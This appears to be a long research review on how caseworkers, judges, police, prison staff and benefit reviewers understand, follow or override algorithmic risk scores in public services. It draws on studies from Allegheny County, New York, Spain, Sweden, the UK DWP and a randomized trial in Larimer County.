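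Some caseworkers admitted in the meetings that they had not read the training materials. One compared the materials to papers in graduate school, where students read the introduction and skip to the results. Others did not know which records the model used or what the score meant, although someone in the room could usually explain the score. Referrals that arrived after 5 p.m. sometimes had no score, and the teams guessed what it would have been.

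The caseworkers' most consequential error was to assume that the score took account of parents' criminal records. Before discussing a referral, the team looked up the parents' history with child protection and with the courts. Caseworkers called both "priors" and thought the model used both, but it had no data on criminal records. One caseworker reasoned that a score was probably low because the only thing on file was a single drunk-driving charge. Since the model did not have that charge, it was a reason to estimate the risk as higher than the score indicated. A caseworker who wrongly believes that a fact is already in the score leaves it out altogether, which is the opposite of the better-known mistake of counting it twice.

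Caseworkers also ignored the most useful figure on the screen, the predicted removal rate at each score, and seem to have taken the middle of the 1–20 scale for the middle of the risk range. One team that was unsure whether to investigate felt that a score of 8 matched their uncertainty. Another caseworker called a 12 "very neutral" and did not know what to do with it. But the chart beside the score showed that an 8 meant a chance of removal under 5 percent. The display gave the score more prominence than the percentages, although the score was easier to misread.

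When a score agreed with the team's view, caseworkers welcomed it and moved on. Eiermann and colleagues found no instance of anyone questioning such a score. When a score disagreed with the team's view, caseworkers looked for reasons it might be wrong. One team screened out a referral despite a score of 19, reasoning that the family's recorded history and the parents' substance use were in the past and that child protection staff had already investigated them.

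Many of the reasons staff gave were sound, because the model did leave out a child's current injury, a new stepparent in the home and the fact that a social worker was already visiting. Others were mistaken. For example, one team attributed a high score to the drinking described in the current report, which the model never uses, though earlier reports of drinking could have affected the score.

The same gaps affect scores that the team agrees with. Suppose caseworkers are inclined to screen out a family and then see a score of 1. If the family has never come to the county's attention before, the low score mostly reflects an empty file and should not reassure anyone. Caseworkers understood that a lack of history can lower a score, and one team attributed a surprisingly low score to it. But they did not raise the point to check a score that confirmed what they already thought.

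Only two decisions changed because of a high score, and in both cases the score led the team to look again at evidence it already had. In the first, the team had planned to screen out an allegation of physical abuse that lacked important details. After seeing a score of 16, one caseworker went back to some lacerations that might have come from scratching, though nobody could rule out abuse. In the second, the team had planned to screen out an allegation of sexual abuse because the child already had an open referral. After a score of 20 made one caseworker uncomfortable, the team alerted the colleagues handling the open case and proposed a single investigation.

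We can't calculate exactly what share of decisions the two changes represent, because Eiermann and colleagues do not report how many of the 207 referrals went to teams that could see the score. The county had chosen those teams at random, and the researchers write only that "a subset" of the referrals went to them. If it was about half, the score changed roughly 2 percent of the decisions in which it was visible. A better denominator would be the referrals in which the score contradicted the team's first view, since only in those could it change the decision, but they do not report that number either.

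They also tested statistically whether decisions followed the scores and found no significant relationship, but this adds little because the estimate is imprecise. Each additional point on the score changed the estimated log-odds of an investigation by −0.02, with a standard error of 0.04. Over the 19 points from the bottom of the scale to the top, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from a fall of about 85 percent in the odds to roughly a tripling. The transcripts are better evidence that caseworkers rarely deferred to the tool.

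The recordings also come from an early period. The county has since updated the model, and the teams moved to virtual meetings during the pandemic. Caseworkers who have used the score for several years may understand it better, although five years of use did not improve understanding in Allegheny County.

### New York City: a score that caseworkers do not see

New York City's Administration for Children's Services, which investigates reports of abuse and neglect, has used its own model, with no vendor involved, since 2018. The New York City Office of Technology & Innovation's *Agency Compliance Reporting of Algorithmic Tools* (2026) describes how it works. On the tenth day of an investigation, the model estimates each child's chance of being the subject of a substantiated allegation of physical or sexual abuse within the next 24 months. The highest child's score becomes the investigation's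 score. A quality assurance unit reviews the roughly 3,000 highest-scoring investigations out of about 50,000 a year.

The agency does not tell caseworkers, families or the families' lawyers when the algorithm flags a case, according to The Markup's *The NYC Algorithm Deciding Which Families Are Under Watch for Child Abuse* (2025). Several lawyers, advocates and parents first learned of the tool from The Markup's reporters, who obtained the agency's internal audit of the model through a public records request. The city's 2026 report supports their account, stating that the agency does not share the scores with investigators or with the quality assurance staff who review the cases.

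The model can affect an investigation even if the investigator never sees a score. After a case is flagged, a senior specialist may call a meeting with the investigators and direct them to take steps they might have skipped, such as interviewing relatives or consulting the agency's lawyers. If the investigator does not know that a model flagged the case, the specialist's concern looks like independent evidence of danger. But the model may have flagged the case because of the same past reports that already worried the investigator, who then counts those reports twice.

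According to the audit, very few children suffer severe harm, so the model's predictions about the hundreds of cases it singles out "are more likely to be incorrect than correct." Knowing this could help investigators treat the review as a precaution rather than a finding. The agency told The Markup that it had not studied how the reviews affect the outcome of a case, including whether a child is removed, and that an experiment would not be feasible. It is therefore unknown whether hiding the scores keeps investigators neutral.

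It is also unclear what now goes into the score. The Markup counted 279 variables in a model trained on cases from 2013 and 2014, including the family's neighborhood, the mother's age and the length in minutes of calls about the child. The agency has since retrained the model on investigations from 2012 to 2022. The New York City Office of Technology & Innovation describes the inputs only as the agency's own records of past and current child welfare involvement. Defector's *New York’s Use Of AI For Family Policing* (2026) criticizes the city's annual disclosures for not describing in detail the training data or how caseworkers use the results. The city's 2026 disclosure gives the dates and size of the training set but doesn't list the variables, so a caseworker can't learn from it whether a family's neighborhood affects the score.

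The agency may be more open with staff about a newer model. Since February 2025, it has used the model to score families who have received preventive services for about 100 days, and senior staff use the results to decide which planning meetings a specialist should attend. One stated aim is to give those specialists and outside providers "consistent, actionable information." The city's report does not say whether either group sees the score or the reasons for it.

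Little is known about what New York's caseworkers think of the city's predictive modeling. The Markup quotes parents, lawyers, advocates and an agency spokesperson, but no caseworker. For *Calculated Risks*, Washington (2026) analyzed more than 1,200 pages of documents on the modeling and interviewed 12 Black parents three times each. The parents described feeling the effects of risk-based decisions they could not see. Washington did not interview staff, but calls for research on how workers interpret the models' results.

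### What interviews and transcripts cannot show

Interviews and recordings can show that staff misunderstand a score, but they are a poor guide to how much it influences them. The Allegheny screener denied ever changing a recommendation, and the denial was exposed only because a researcher happened to be watching. Transcripts also miss a score's influence when a caseworker sees a 20 and becomes more worried without saying so. Measuring influence requires comparing decisions made with and without the score. Haim and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, were able to do this because a western county's software displayed scores only in morning meetings. They found modest effects that faded over time.

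The people studied may not have behaved as they usually do. Allegheny's staff volunteered to take part, and a caseworker in Douglas County remarked on camera that researchers were watching. Each study also covers a single office, so a study of thirteen people in Pittsburgh can show that a misunderstanding exists, but not how common it is among call screeners elsewhere.

Neither team reports what later happened to the children, so the studies can't show whether the staff's decisions were right. Overriding a high score because the father is in jail sounds reasonable. So does screening out a referral with a score of 19 about a boy who, in one Douglas caseworker's words, "eventually made it home from school that day."

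The largest gap in these studies is that neither team gave some staff a fuller explanation of the score and compared their decisions with those of colleagues who had none. Several Allegheny screeners thought they would use the score better if they understood it, and one expected to pay more attention to it. They may be right, but comparing the two counties can't show whether they are. Douglas caseworkers felt freer to ignore a score, which could be because they had more formal training, but also because they decided in groups, faced no mandatory screen-ins or had only recently begun using the tool.

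## Field studies and case reports from courts, police, prisons and public services

Child protection staff misread scores even when the method was public. Staff in courts, prisons and employment offices are often just as poorly informed, but they differ widely in how closely they follow a score. Some judges ignored their tool, while Spanish police accept nearly every score. Public bodies own or require the tools in these cases, so vendor secrecy explains little of the findings below.

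### Judges who ignored a public tool

The American debate about risk scores in court has centered on COMPAS, whose secrecy led Wisconsin's Supreme Court, in the Loomis case, to require a written warning to judges. Pennsylvania's sentencing commission instead developed its own Sentence Risk Assessment Instrument and published the method. After years of public opposition, the commission weakened the tool. The version that took effect in 2020 flags defendants with an unusually low or high estimated risk of reoffending, and judges are advised to get more information about them, typically from a pre-sentence investigation report.

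For *Ghosting the Machine* (2023), Dasha Pruss interviewed 23 judges and other officials in Pennsylvania's criminal courts. The judges overwhelmingly ignored the risk-scoring tool, calling it "useless" and "a waste of time." Pruss attributes this to county customs about pre-sentence reports, the state sentencing commission's changes to the tool, and poor communication with judges about it, rather than to a general distrust of algorithms. For example, the tool's advice to order a report doesn't help a judge who already orders one for every defendant.

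Judges have a reason to say their sentences are entirely their own, and the Allegheny screener who wrongly denied ever following a score shows how unreliable such statements can be. But the judges' account is easier to believe because this tool gave them only a suggestion, which they could ignore without consequence. Explaining the model better might also not have changed much, because the output did not help with a decision they were making.

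### Police and prison staff who rarely changed the score

Police in Spain have used VioGén, software owned by the Interior Ministry, since 2007 to assess the risk of further violence against women who report violence by a partner or former partner. An officer answers a set of standard questions, and the software returns a risk level that determines how much police protection the woman gets. Officers can raise the level but not lower it.

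According to a 2024 New York Times investigation, officers accept the score about 95 percent of the time. That figure doesn't measure how often they agree with it, because an officer who thinks the level is too high cannot record the disagreement. The investigation also cited a judicial review of 98 killings of women whom the system had assessed, 55 of whom had been rated at negligible or low risk. Police have assessed hundreds of thousands of women and very few were later killed, so the review doesn't show that a low level is usually wrong. But an officer should not treat a low level as a reason to stop looking for danger. In 2025 the ministry introduced a new version, VioGén 2, and dropped the negligible level, whose name had encouraged that mistake.

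Catalonia's justice department owns RisCanvi, a tool that estimates several risks for each prisoner, including violent reoffending and self-harm. Prison staff fill in the items from interviews and files, and the results inform decisions about leave and parole. The department has said staff change the result in only 3.2 percent of cases. But a 2024 external audit by Eticas, a Spanish organization that examines algorithms, found that many staff who worked with RisCanvi did not trust it and had no training in how it worked or how it weighted the items.

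Staff who distrust a score but don't change it may be avoiding extra work or blame. They may also have less need to change it than the 3.2 percent figure suggests, because that figure excludes other ways of acting on their doubts. A psychologist can keep a "high" rating and still recommend leave, or can rate a doubtful item more leniently before the software calculates the score.

### What model builders say about their users

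In late 2016, Veale and colleagues interviewed people who built, bought or managed models. The interviewees' accounts of frontline staff are secondhand, but these people had seen how users in several services reacted to a model. The researchers took notes instead of recording the interviews because many agencies forbid recording.

A modeler in a justice ministry, whose work helped allocate prison courses, said that staff might use a model's output only when it matched their intuition. Douglas County's caseworkers likewise welcomed scores that agreed with them. Reactions varied within one police force. A former head of predictive policing said that helicopter pilots resented a model's directions because they were used to choosing where to fly. Motorcycle officers, sent from one high-risk area to the next to catch offenders, told the modelers "this is why we joined." Both groups reacted to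 how the model changed their work, and their reactions had little to do with understanding how it worked.

Police forces also gave their staff different rules about discretion. One city let officers choose from the model's top few predictions, mainly so that they would accept the system. A regional force's ethics committee advised staff to work down a list of vulnerable victims in order, although staff could always use their professional judgment to override it. A national policing project had local intelligence officers review the areas with high predictions because they might have information the model lacked, such as that the local government had just changed all the locks in a building that burglars had been targeting.

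Agencies did explain their models, but often to managers rather than frontline staff. Two tax agencies could have built neural networks but often chose simpler models because these were easier to explain internally. A contractor scoring gang members for knife crime agreed with the police on a target accuracy of about 75 percent and cut the number of variables from 18,000 to eight. Even so, one tax analyst found that clients lost faith in a model that left out their favorite risk indicators, whatever its results.

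That analyst's agency kept risk indicators from its auditors but was more open with its call center operators. When a new system began refusing deductions that the agency had wrongly allowed in earlier years, the agency built a tool that gave operators an explanation for each taxpayer, because they had to answer callers who complained. The researchers could not tell whether the new system used machine learning or fixed rules.

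### Why 20 percent precision can look like 100 percent accuracy

The police modeler's crash predictions looked almost perfect when measured by accuracy, the share of all predictions that are right. Precision, the share of alarms that are right, can be much lower when the event is rare.

The modeler had 40 million records but did not say how many involved a crash. Suppose that 4,000 did, and that the model raised 5,000 alarms, of which 1,000 were correct. It then made 4,000 false alarms and missed 3,000 crashes, so:

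*precision = 1,000 / 5,000 = 20 percent*

*accuracy = (40,000,000 − 7,000) / 40,000,000 = 99.98 percent*

Nearly all of that accuracy comes from records where the model predicted no crash and none happened. A senior manager who sees only the accuracy figure will think the model is rarely wrong, but an officer sent to the places where it predicts crashes will find no crash at four out of five of them.

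In this example a crash occurs in one record in 10,000, so a precision of 20 percent means that an alarm raises the chance of a crash 2,000-fold. That is easily good enough for deciding where to park a patrol car, but it would be worrying if each alarm led officials to stop a family's benefits. Staff have to weigh the precision against the harm a false alarm does to the person concerned.

### Caseworkers who adjusted the inputs

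Some staff work with an algorithm every day without thinking of it as one. *A Framework of High-Stakes Algorithmic Decision-Making for the Public Sector* (Saxena, Badillo-Urquiola and colleagues, 2021) reports on eight months at a Midwestern agency that looks after about 1,300 children under a state contract. The researchers observed 55 meetings and interviewed 20 staff members. The state required caseworkers to complete the Child and Adolescent Needs and Strengths (CANS) form when a child entered care and every six months after that. Caseworkers rated the child's behavior and mental health needs, and the system used the ratings to recommend a level of foster care and calculate the foster parents' pay. CANS measures present needs and does not predict a future event, so it is not strictly a risk score, but the study shows what staff do when they supply the data for a number that matters to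 them.

Seventeen of the 20 staff did not recognize CANS, or another tool they used in meetings, as an algorithm. The CANS training materials describe it as an algorithm, and the agency's caseworkers had to pass a certification to use it. Part of the problem was vocabulary. When the interviewer asked one consultant how CANS worked, she answered at once that "we put in the scores, and it generates the rate." Because case managers, data specialists and finance staff each handled part of the tool, most of the staff could not say who was in charge of it, and a caseworker who thought a result was wrong had no obvious person to tell.

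Eighteen of the 20 people interviewed knew that caseworkers raised children's scores so that foster parents would be paid more. The rules gave caseworkers a strong motive, because a foster parent who helped a child recover would be paid less after the next assessment. Some foster parents had given up children they could no longer afford to look after. Caseworkers could request an exceptional payment instead, but this took time and a supervisor's approval, and they had heavy caseloads. Half of those interviewed said that new caseworkers learned from colleagues and experience how to work around the form. Eight did not regard the resulting decisions as unethical or unsound.

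Inflated ratings could harm children, because the ratings also determined which services they received. One case manager described a child who was sent to therapy because the ratings exaggerated the child's behavior. The therapist asked why the child was sad, and the child denied being sad. The agency also used the scores to track children's mental health, so inflated ratings distorted the record of whether they were getting better. However, nobody compared the ratings with independent assessments, and the interviews can't show how many were inflated or by how much.

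This is much stronger evidence of gaming than the single admission from Allegheny County, and it weakens the case for secrecy as a remedy. Caseworkers could game the ratings without knowing the weights. They only had to know that worse ratings brought more money, which anyone would discover after a few assessments. The agency's managers took a different approach with their own tool, Seven Essential Ingredients, which teams used to discuss and rate a child's recovery from trauma. They refused to combine its seven ratings into one index because they thought staff were more likely to manipulate a single number. Most staff liked this tool, which had no payment attached.

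The agency's checklist for sex trafficking had the opposite problem. Staff could see exactly why it flagged a child but could do nothing about it. The team had to refer any child with three "at-risk" indicators, or a single more serious one, to a specialist unit. One supervisor had to refer a 12-year-old boy whose behavior the team had long understood as the result of earlier sexual trauma. The specialists complained that such referrals left them less time for the children who needed their help. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare*, a longer ethnography by two of the same researchers, describes the extra "repair work" that caseworkers do to fix what such tools disrupt.

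### Reasons that Swedish caseworkers could not use

Sweden's Public Employment Service gives caseworkers more explanation than most agencies do. When a caseworker meets a jobseeker to discuss the agency's Prepare and Match support program, the screen shows a recommendation and a ranked list of ten factors behind it. But Berman cites interviews in which caseworkers still found the results baffling, including one who said, "One cannot really figure out why one got a particular decision."

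The agency uses a neural network that takes personal details, such as age and education, and data on the local area, and estimates a jobseeker's chance of finding work within six months. A separate rule combines that estimate with how long the person has been unemployed and places them in one of three groups: too near to the job market, suitable for the program, or too far away. Only the suitable group gets a place. The agency sets the boundaries partly to match the number of places it can afford, and sometimes moves them. A jobseeker can therefore go from "suitable" to "too far away" without any change in their circumstances.

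The agency ranks factors with a technique called LIME. LIME builds a simple model that imitates the neural network for cases close to the one being assessed, then measures how much each factor contributes to the simple model's result. The ranking is an approximation, and LIME can produce different explanations of the same prediction. The ranking also explains only the estimated chance of finding work, not the rule's recommendation.

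Berman gives the example of a 50-year-old who has been out of work for two weeks and has an estimated 40 percent chance of finding a job. The rule classes this person as too near to the job market because they have been unemployed so briefly. If age considerably lowered the estimated chance, it will appear among the important factors, and a reader will assume that being 50 helped put this person "near" a job, when it actually counted against that classification. Berman's analysis concerns the shorter list of factors in letters to jobseekers, but caseworkers get similar information and could make the same mistake.

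Caseworkers can do little about their doubts. The agency instructs them mainly to follow the recommendation. To overrule a refusal, they must contact a special working group, and some are reluctant to try because the group rarely allows exceptions. Berman does not report how often they succeed. Caseworkers also sign the decision letter, but the software writes the reasons in it. They cannot check those reasons, and the agency tells caseworkers not to change them.

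A simpler model would avoid much of this. Denmark's employment service has used a decision tree with only five variables. It predicts an 83 percent risk of future unemployment for any jobseeker who is not confident of finding work, whatever their other answers. A caseworker can see that rule and ask the jobseeker about it, even if the rule seems crude.

### British reviewers who are not told about the model

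Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) goes furthest in keeping a model from the staff who use it. In November 2026, IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* reported that the department was testing a model to choose which claims for Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, should get a Targeted Case Review. The department said that staff would make all the decisions. Welfare Benefits Unit's *Targeted Case Review* explains that these reviews check whether people are getting the right amount, and that a claim at risk of being incorrect may involve an overpayment, an underpayment or fraud. A reviewer who knows that a model chose the claim would also need to know which of these the model was meant to detect.

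Parliament has learned little about what frontline staff are told. In UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), Conservative MP Ben Spencer asked how many claims AI models had referred for investigation each year since 2023, what share investigators had upheld, and how the rates differed between groups. The department answered on October 22 that it does not use such models to refer claims "directly" for fraud investigation, and it gave none of the figures. That answer could be accurate even if a model sends claims to a reviewer, who then refers the suspicious ones. The answer mentions the expansion of Targeted Case Reviews but not how the department selects cases or what it tells reviewers.

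The department has disclosed more about an older model, which checks new claimants' requests for advances on their first regular payment. According to DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, a transparency record published in December 2025, the model sends high-risk requests to an employee, who approves or declines them. The employee does not see a risk rating and is not told that a model made the referral. The department also refers requests from a control group, so a referral does not always mean that the model flagged the request.

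Not telling reviewers which requests the model flagged is a sensible way to test it. If they knew, they might look harder at those requests and reject more of them, which would make the model appear better than it is. Because they don't know, the department can compare their decisions fairly, and it reports that the model is about three times as effective as random selection at finding fraud risk. Reviewers also can't defer to a score they haven't seen. The drawback is that they can't tell the department that the model keeps flagging a harmless pattern, or look first at whatever made a request seem risky.

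DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), a fairness assessment, used reviewers' decisions to check the model's flags. It found that the model flagged some age groups more often than people aged 35 to 44, although reviewers were less likely to reject those groups' flagged requests. The model also flagged non-UK nationals more often than UK nationals, but reviewers rejected flagged requests from both groups at an equivalent rate. The department decided to retrain the model. The assessment counts a request as fraudulent when a reviewer rejects it, so if reviewers are too suspicious of one group, their decisions will make the model's flags for that group look justified.

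Schofield (2025), the department's most senior official, told MPs in *DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing* that staff had rejected about 7,000 high-risk requests over three years, which directly saved less than £5 million. But it is impossible to work out how often reviewers disagree with the model, because the department withholds the scale of its use. The department also withholds the model's development data and architecture, all under a law enforcement exemption in the freedom of information law. The Stack reported that Schofield had earlier argued that publishing too much could help fraudsters. The department withholds information from reviewers for a different reason, to limit human bias, which would still apply if every detail were public.

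### Rank, time and legal duty

| Tool | Who controls it | What staff see | How staff can depart from it | Recorded departures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pennsylvania sentencing tool | State sentencing commission | Advice to get more information | Ignore it | Judges interviewed overwhelmingly ignored it |
| VioGén | Spain's Interior Ministry | A risk level | Raise the level, but not lower it | About 5 percent |
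| RisCanvi | Catalonia's justice department | Several risk levels | Change the result | 3.2 percent |
| CANS | Required by a state child welfare department | A care level and a payment | Request an exceptional payment | No count, but staff described inflated entries as common |
| Swedish employment tool | Public Employment Service | A recommendation and ten factors | Ask a special group to reverse a refusal | Unknown |
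| UK advances model | DWP | A referral, with no score or mention of a model | Approve the request | Unknown |

As in child protection, staff in most of these cases knew little about how the tool reached its result. But how much they knew does not explain how often they departed from that result. Pennsylvania's judges and Catalonia's prison staff were both poorly informed, yet the judges ignored their tool and the prison staff left almost every score unchanged. The difference seems to depend more on what staff were allowed to do and how much trouble it caused them.

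Rank explains some of this. A judge can disregard advice without a supervisor's permission, while a Swedish caseworker has to persuade a group that usually refuses. Caseworkers in the Midwest were short of time, so they tended to change a rating, which was quicker than asking for an exception. The same caseworkers were legally required to refer possible trafficking victims, even when they understood the flag and had good reasons to think it was mistaken.

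The comparison is rough because the tools also differ in quality and in the decisions they inform. If staff rarely depart from the scores, they could be deferring to bad scores, or the scores could usually be right. Telling these apart requires records of individual decisions and their outcomes.

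## Override records and trials of deployed scores

Allegheny County has records of individual decisions and their outcomes. These are unusually informative because the county's screening tool accidentally displayed some wrong scores from August 2016 until February 2019. Researchers later obtained the scores that should have appeared, so they could check whether screeners who knew little about the model had followed its mistakes.

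### The Allegheny calculation error

The original tool contained two models. One predicted a child's removal from home and the other predicted another referral, and the screen displayed the highest score that either model gave any child in the family. The software calculated the scores using facts it looked up in the county's databases, but some lookups wrongly returned zero. A family with several past referrals could therefore be scored as if it had none. Most displayed scores were still correct or nearly so, and the wrong ones were usually too low.

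*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the displayed scores with the corrected ones. The analysis covered 11,802 referrals, after excluding those that the law required the county to investigate, referrals of families already under investigation, and those without a score.

Referrals with the same displayed score had widely different chances of being investigated, which would not have happened if screeners had simply followed the tool. Among referrals that displayed a score of 11 to 15, screeners investigated almost 60 percent of those whose correct score was higher, but only about 30 percent of the rest. When the correct removal score was 18 or more, which should have triggered the mandatory screen-in rule, they investigated at about the same rate whatever score appeared, even when the displayed removal score was more than 12 points too low.

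Staff paid some attention to the tool. After it was introduced, they investigated 71 percent of the referrals that a correct calculation would have flagged as mandatory, up from 58 percent, while the share of all referrals they investigated stayed at about 45 percent.

Investigators never saw the score, so their decisions offer a partial check on the screeners' decisions. Among investigated families in the 11 to 15 band, they accepted for services more than half of those with underestimated scores, compared with 15 percent of the others. This suggests that the screeners had good reasons for sending those families on. It provides no evidence about the families they screened out.

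*Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cheng and Chouldechova, 2022) reports that screeners did not know about the error in the scores. But they had heard the caller's account, and they could open the family's correct history in another program. Many had decided cases from these two sources before the tool existed, and they seem to have continued to do so.

In a later paper with the same main title, *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova reanalyzed the error and found that it was not random. They compared referrals with the same correct score, allowing for the month, the screener and the type of allegation. Families whose displayed score was too low had about 1.7 times the odds of being investigated. Once investigated, they had about 2.8 times the odds of being accepted for services or having an old case reopened. These families were apparently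 in more trouble than the correct score indicated, and something in the call or the file may have made that clear. Part of what looks like skill at correcting scores may therefore be an ordinary response to more worrying cases.

The corrected scores are also flawed because they rely on records that staff had sometimes updated in the meantime, for example to name a different perpetrator. An investigation could produce such updates and raise the corrected score, which would make the screener who ordered the investigation look more perceptive. The researchers think these updates affected the scores much less than the false zeros did.

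Screeners compensated less for scores that were too high than for scores that were too low. Cheng and Chouldechova compared referrals that had the same displayed score and similar case details. An underestimate raised the chance of an investigation by about 12 percentage points, but an overestimate lowered it by less than 4. Staff may worry more about missing an endangered child than about investigating a family needlessly, or an inflated score may be harder to recognize.

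The evidence on wrongly displayed mandatory flags is mixed. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that staff investigated 57 percent of the referrals that were flagged by mistake, compared with 66 percent of all flagged referrals, which suggests that they caught some of the errors. But Fogliato and colleagues, who had only 41 such referrals in their data, found that a mistaken flag seemed to make an investigation more likely, and that those investigations seemed less likely to lead to services. Neither result met the strict standard of significance they had set. Still, the pattern fits what Allegheny's staff told Kawakami and colleagues about written justifications and monthly meetings on overrides, which could lead a screener to let a flag stand despite doubting it.

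### Experience and the error

De-Arteaga and colleagues suspected that experience had protected the screeners, because people who had learned the job before 2016 knew how to read a family's file without a score. Staff hired later might not know how to do this.

Cheng and Chouldechova used records from 76 screeners to compare staff with different levels of experience. Eleven had handled at least 300 referrals both before and after the tool arrived, 16 had started afterward, and 49 were temporary or occasional. In referrals without a mandatory flag, an underestimated score raised the chance of an investigation by about 14 percentage points for the experienced staff, 15 for the newer staff and 14 for the temporary or occasional staff. The differences between the groups were not statistically significant.

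Newer staff did follow the displayed score a little more closely. Each extra point raised the chance of an investigation by 1.1 percentage points in their cases and by 0.8 in the veterans' cases. The veterans also investigated more families at every score. The study has no data on harm to children, so it can't show whether the veterans were wisely cautious or investigated too much. The newer staff worked in the same office as the veterans and may have learned their habits, so the result doesn't show what would happen in an office where nobody remembered working without a score.

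### Do staff need to understand a model to resist its errors?

The Allegheny error is evidence against the claim that disclosure is always necessary. Before the launch, the county gave its screeners a three-hour training session on how developers had built the model and how well it predicted. But the screen showed no reasons for a score, and by the time Kawakami and colleagues visited, few screeners remembered learning which features the model used. Their decisions still followed the facts more closely than they followed the wrong scores, apparently because they could read the underlying records and were free to disagree with the tool.

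Some scoring errors are easier for screeners to catch than others. When software misreads a number, the correct number still exists and a screener may come across it. But if the outcome a model predicts is a poor proxy for the danger staff care about, the score can mislead even when the family's file is accurate, and only a screener who knows which outcome the model predicts could see the problem.

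The error also lasted for two and a half years. Screeners compensated for it case by case without identifying it, so the county could not use their complaints to correct the scores. De-Arteaga and colleagues think that staff might have detected the fault if the screen had displayed the model's inputs. A zero beside "past referrals" would look odd to someone who had just read about four of them. But the researchers also see a risk that staff would have trusted the summary, stopped opening the original records, and missed more endangered children. The Allegheny data can't settle this, because every screener had the same display.

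### Two comparisons of racial disparity

Research on the Allegheny tool has led to headline claims that workers reduce the algorithm's racial disparities and that the algorithm reduces racial disparities in workers' decisions. These claims seem to conflict, but figures from Fogliato and colleagues help show how both can be true.

| Who decides | Investigated, at least one Black child on the referral | Investigated, all other referrals | Gap in percentage points |
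|---|---|---|---|
| Staff before the tool | 68% | 59% | 9 |
| Staff with the tool | 62% | 53% | 9 |
| The tool alone (simulated) | 66% | 51% | 15 |

The last row is hypothetical. It assumes the county would have investigated referrals starting with the highest displayed scores until it reached its usual number of investigations.

*How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), by Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues, also compares workers' decisions with those the algorithm would hypothetically have made alone. It reports that workers reduced the gap between Black and white children from 20 percentage points to 9. The researchers attribute the reduction to workers' broader assessment of each family and their adjustments for what the algorithm could not take into account.

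*Algorithms, Humans and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2023) instead used workers' earlier decisions as the baseline. The study examined more than 100,000 referrals from 2010 to 2020 and measured how the gap between Black and white children changed once the tool was in use. The gap in investigation rates, initially 10.9 percentage points, narrowed by 2.0 points. Among families with the same risk score and similar referrals, a gap of 5.9 points narrowed by 2.7. Among investigated families, the gap in removals within three months, initially 3.9 points, narrowed by 3.1.

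Two of the three authors had built the tool under contract to Allegheny County and were still working with the county on other projects. They disclose this and state that the county did not commission the analysis. Their interest in the result is a reason to look closely at the method, which is valid only if nothing else changed the gap at the same time. They checked this for the removal figures by using a comparison group of allegations that state law requires the county to investigate whatever the score. Relative to that group, the gap narrowed in cases where staff could choose whether to investigate.

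A county needs the comparison with its staff's earlier decisions when deciding whether to adopt a score, and the comparison with the tool alone when deciding whether to let it make decisions without staff. Rittenhouse and colleagues object that the tool's designers never intended it to work without people, but the simulation is still a useful warning to any agency that plans to discourage overrides.

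The gap may have narrowed without benefiting Black families, because the tool appears to have increased investigations of high-scoring white children. The largest change was among referrals with the highest scores, where the gap fell by 8.8 points from about 10.6. Most of these referrals were also subject to the rule that made investigation the default, so the rule may explain more of the change than anything staff learned from the score. The study draws no conclusion about whether families were better off.

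The two studies still disagree about the gap, which Fogliato and colleagues found did not change after the tool was introduced. Their data end in December 2017, while the other study's run to 2020 and cover two updates to the model. They also compared referrals involving Black children with all other referrals, including those involving children who were neither Black nor white. They could easily have missed a shift of 2 points in their smaller sample.

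Cheng and Chouldechova found that the calculation error made white children's scores too high more often than Black children's. Referrals involving Black children were 3.5 percentage points more likely to lead to an investigation than those involving white children with the same displayed score, but the difference fell to 0.2 points once the researchers accounted for the error.

### A randomized trial in Larimer County

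The best evidence that a score can help staff comes from a trial Grimon and Mills ran in Larimer County from November 2020 to March 2022. It covered 4,681 children on 2,832 referrals. The researchers randomly assigned each household to have its score either shown to the screening team or hidden, and a household reported again stayed in its original group. About 170 workers took part, in teams of about five. They wrote down the score in at least 73 percent of the cases where it was available.

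Grimon and Mills measured harm through statewide hospital records, which don't depend on the child protection agency's decisions. They combined six kinds of visit that can indicate abuse or neglect, including injuries and avoidable emergency visits, into one index. Access to the score lowered the index by 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046), about a tenth of the difference between children the county placed in foster care and those it did not. Injury admissions fell by 21 percent, from an average of 0.166 per child to about 0.132.

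These estimates are imprecise. The 95 percent confidence interval for injuries runs from a fall of about 43 percent to a rise of about 2 percent. All six kinds of visit became less common, but none of the six changes was statistically significant at the 5 percent level. The researchers had chosen the six outcomes in advance, but not how to combine them. In an analysis they had not planned, they also found 60 percent fewer children in the worst 1 percent of the index. Judging by the trial, the score probably prevented some harm, but the amount is very uncertain.

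The teams with access to the score chose different families to investigate than the teams without it, but they did not investigate more families overall or more of the families with high scores. The children they screened out went on to have fewer worrying hospital visits than those screened out by teams without the score. When they ordered an investigation, the investigator found an injury on about 11 percent of the children, compared with 6 percent in the other group.

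The teams' written notes suggest an explanation. With the score available, workers more often mentioned siblings or custody, and more often distinguished new events from old ones, each by about 4 percentage points. Grimon and Mills think the score gave workers a quick summary of a family's history, which freed them to consider what had changed. The benefit was concentrated in difficult cases, such as those where workers expressed uncertainty in the notes or the discussion lasted at least 15 minutes.

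The trial also gives evidence on the quality of overrides. Among children who scored 20 but were never investigated, the later harm index was almost 0.6 standard deviations above average when teams could not see the score, but only 0.1 above when teams saw it and still chose not to investigate. The difference falls just short of conventional significance (p = 0.07), but it suggests that these overrides were mostly sound and that requiring an investigation at 20 would have added little.

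Grimon and Mills also simulated a county that investigated the 30 percent of children with the highest scores and ignored its staff's judgment. They could not observe how an investigation would have affected children whom staff had screened out, so they tried a range of possible benefits and made assumptions that favored the algorithm. When they assumed realistic benefits, staff who had the score did slightly better than the algorithm alone, though the difference was not statistically significant.

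The results on race are less certain because the trial included only 170 Black children, and some of the groups compared may have had as few as 23. Without the score, teams were 60 percentage points more likely to investigate a low-scoring Black child than a low-scoring child of another race. The rates were similar when teams had the score.

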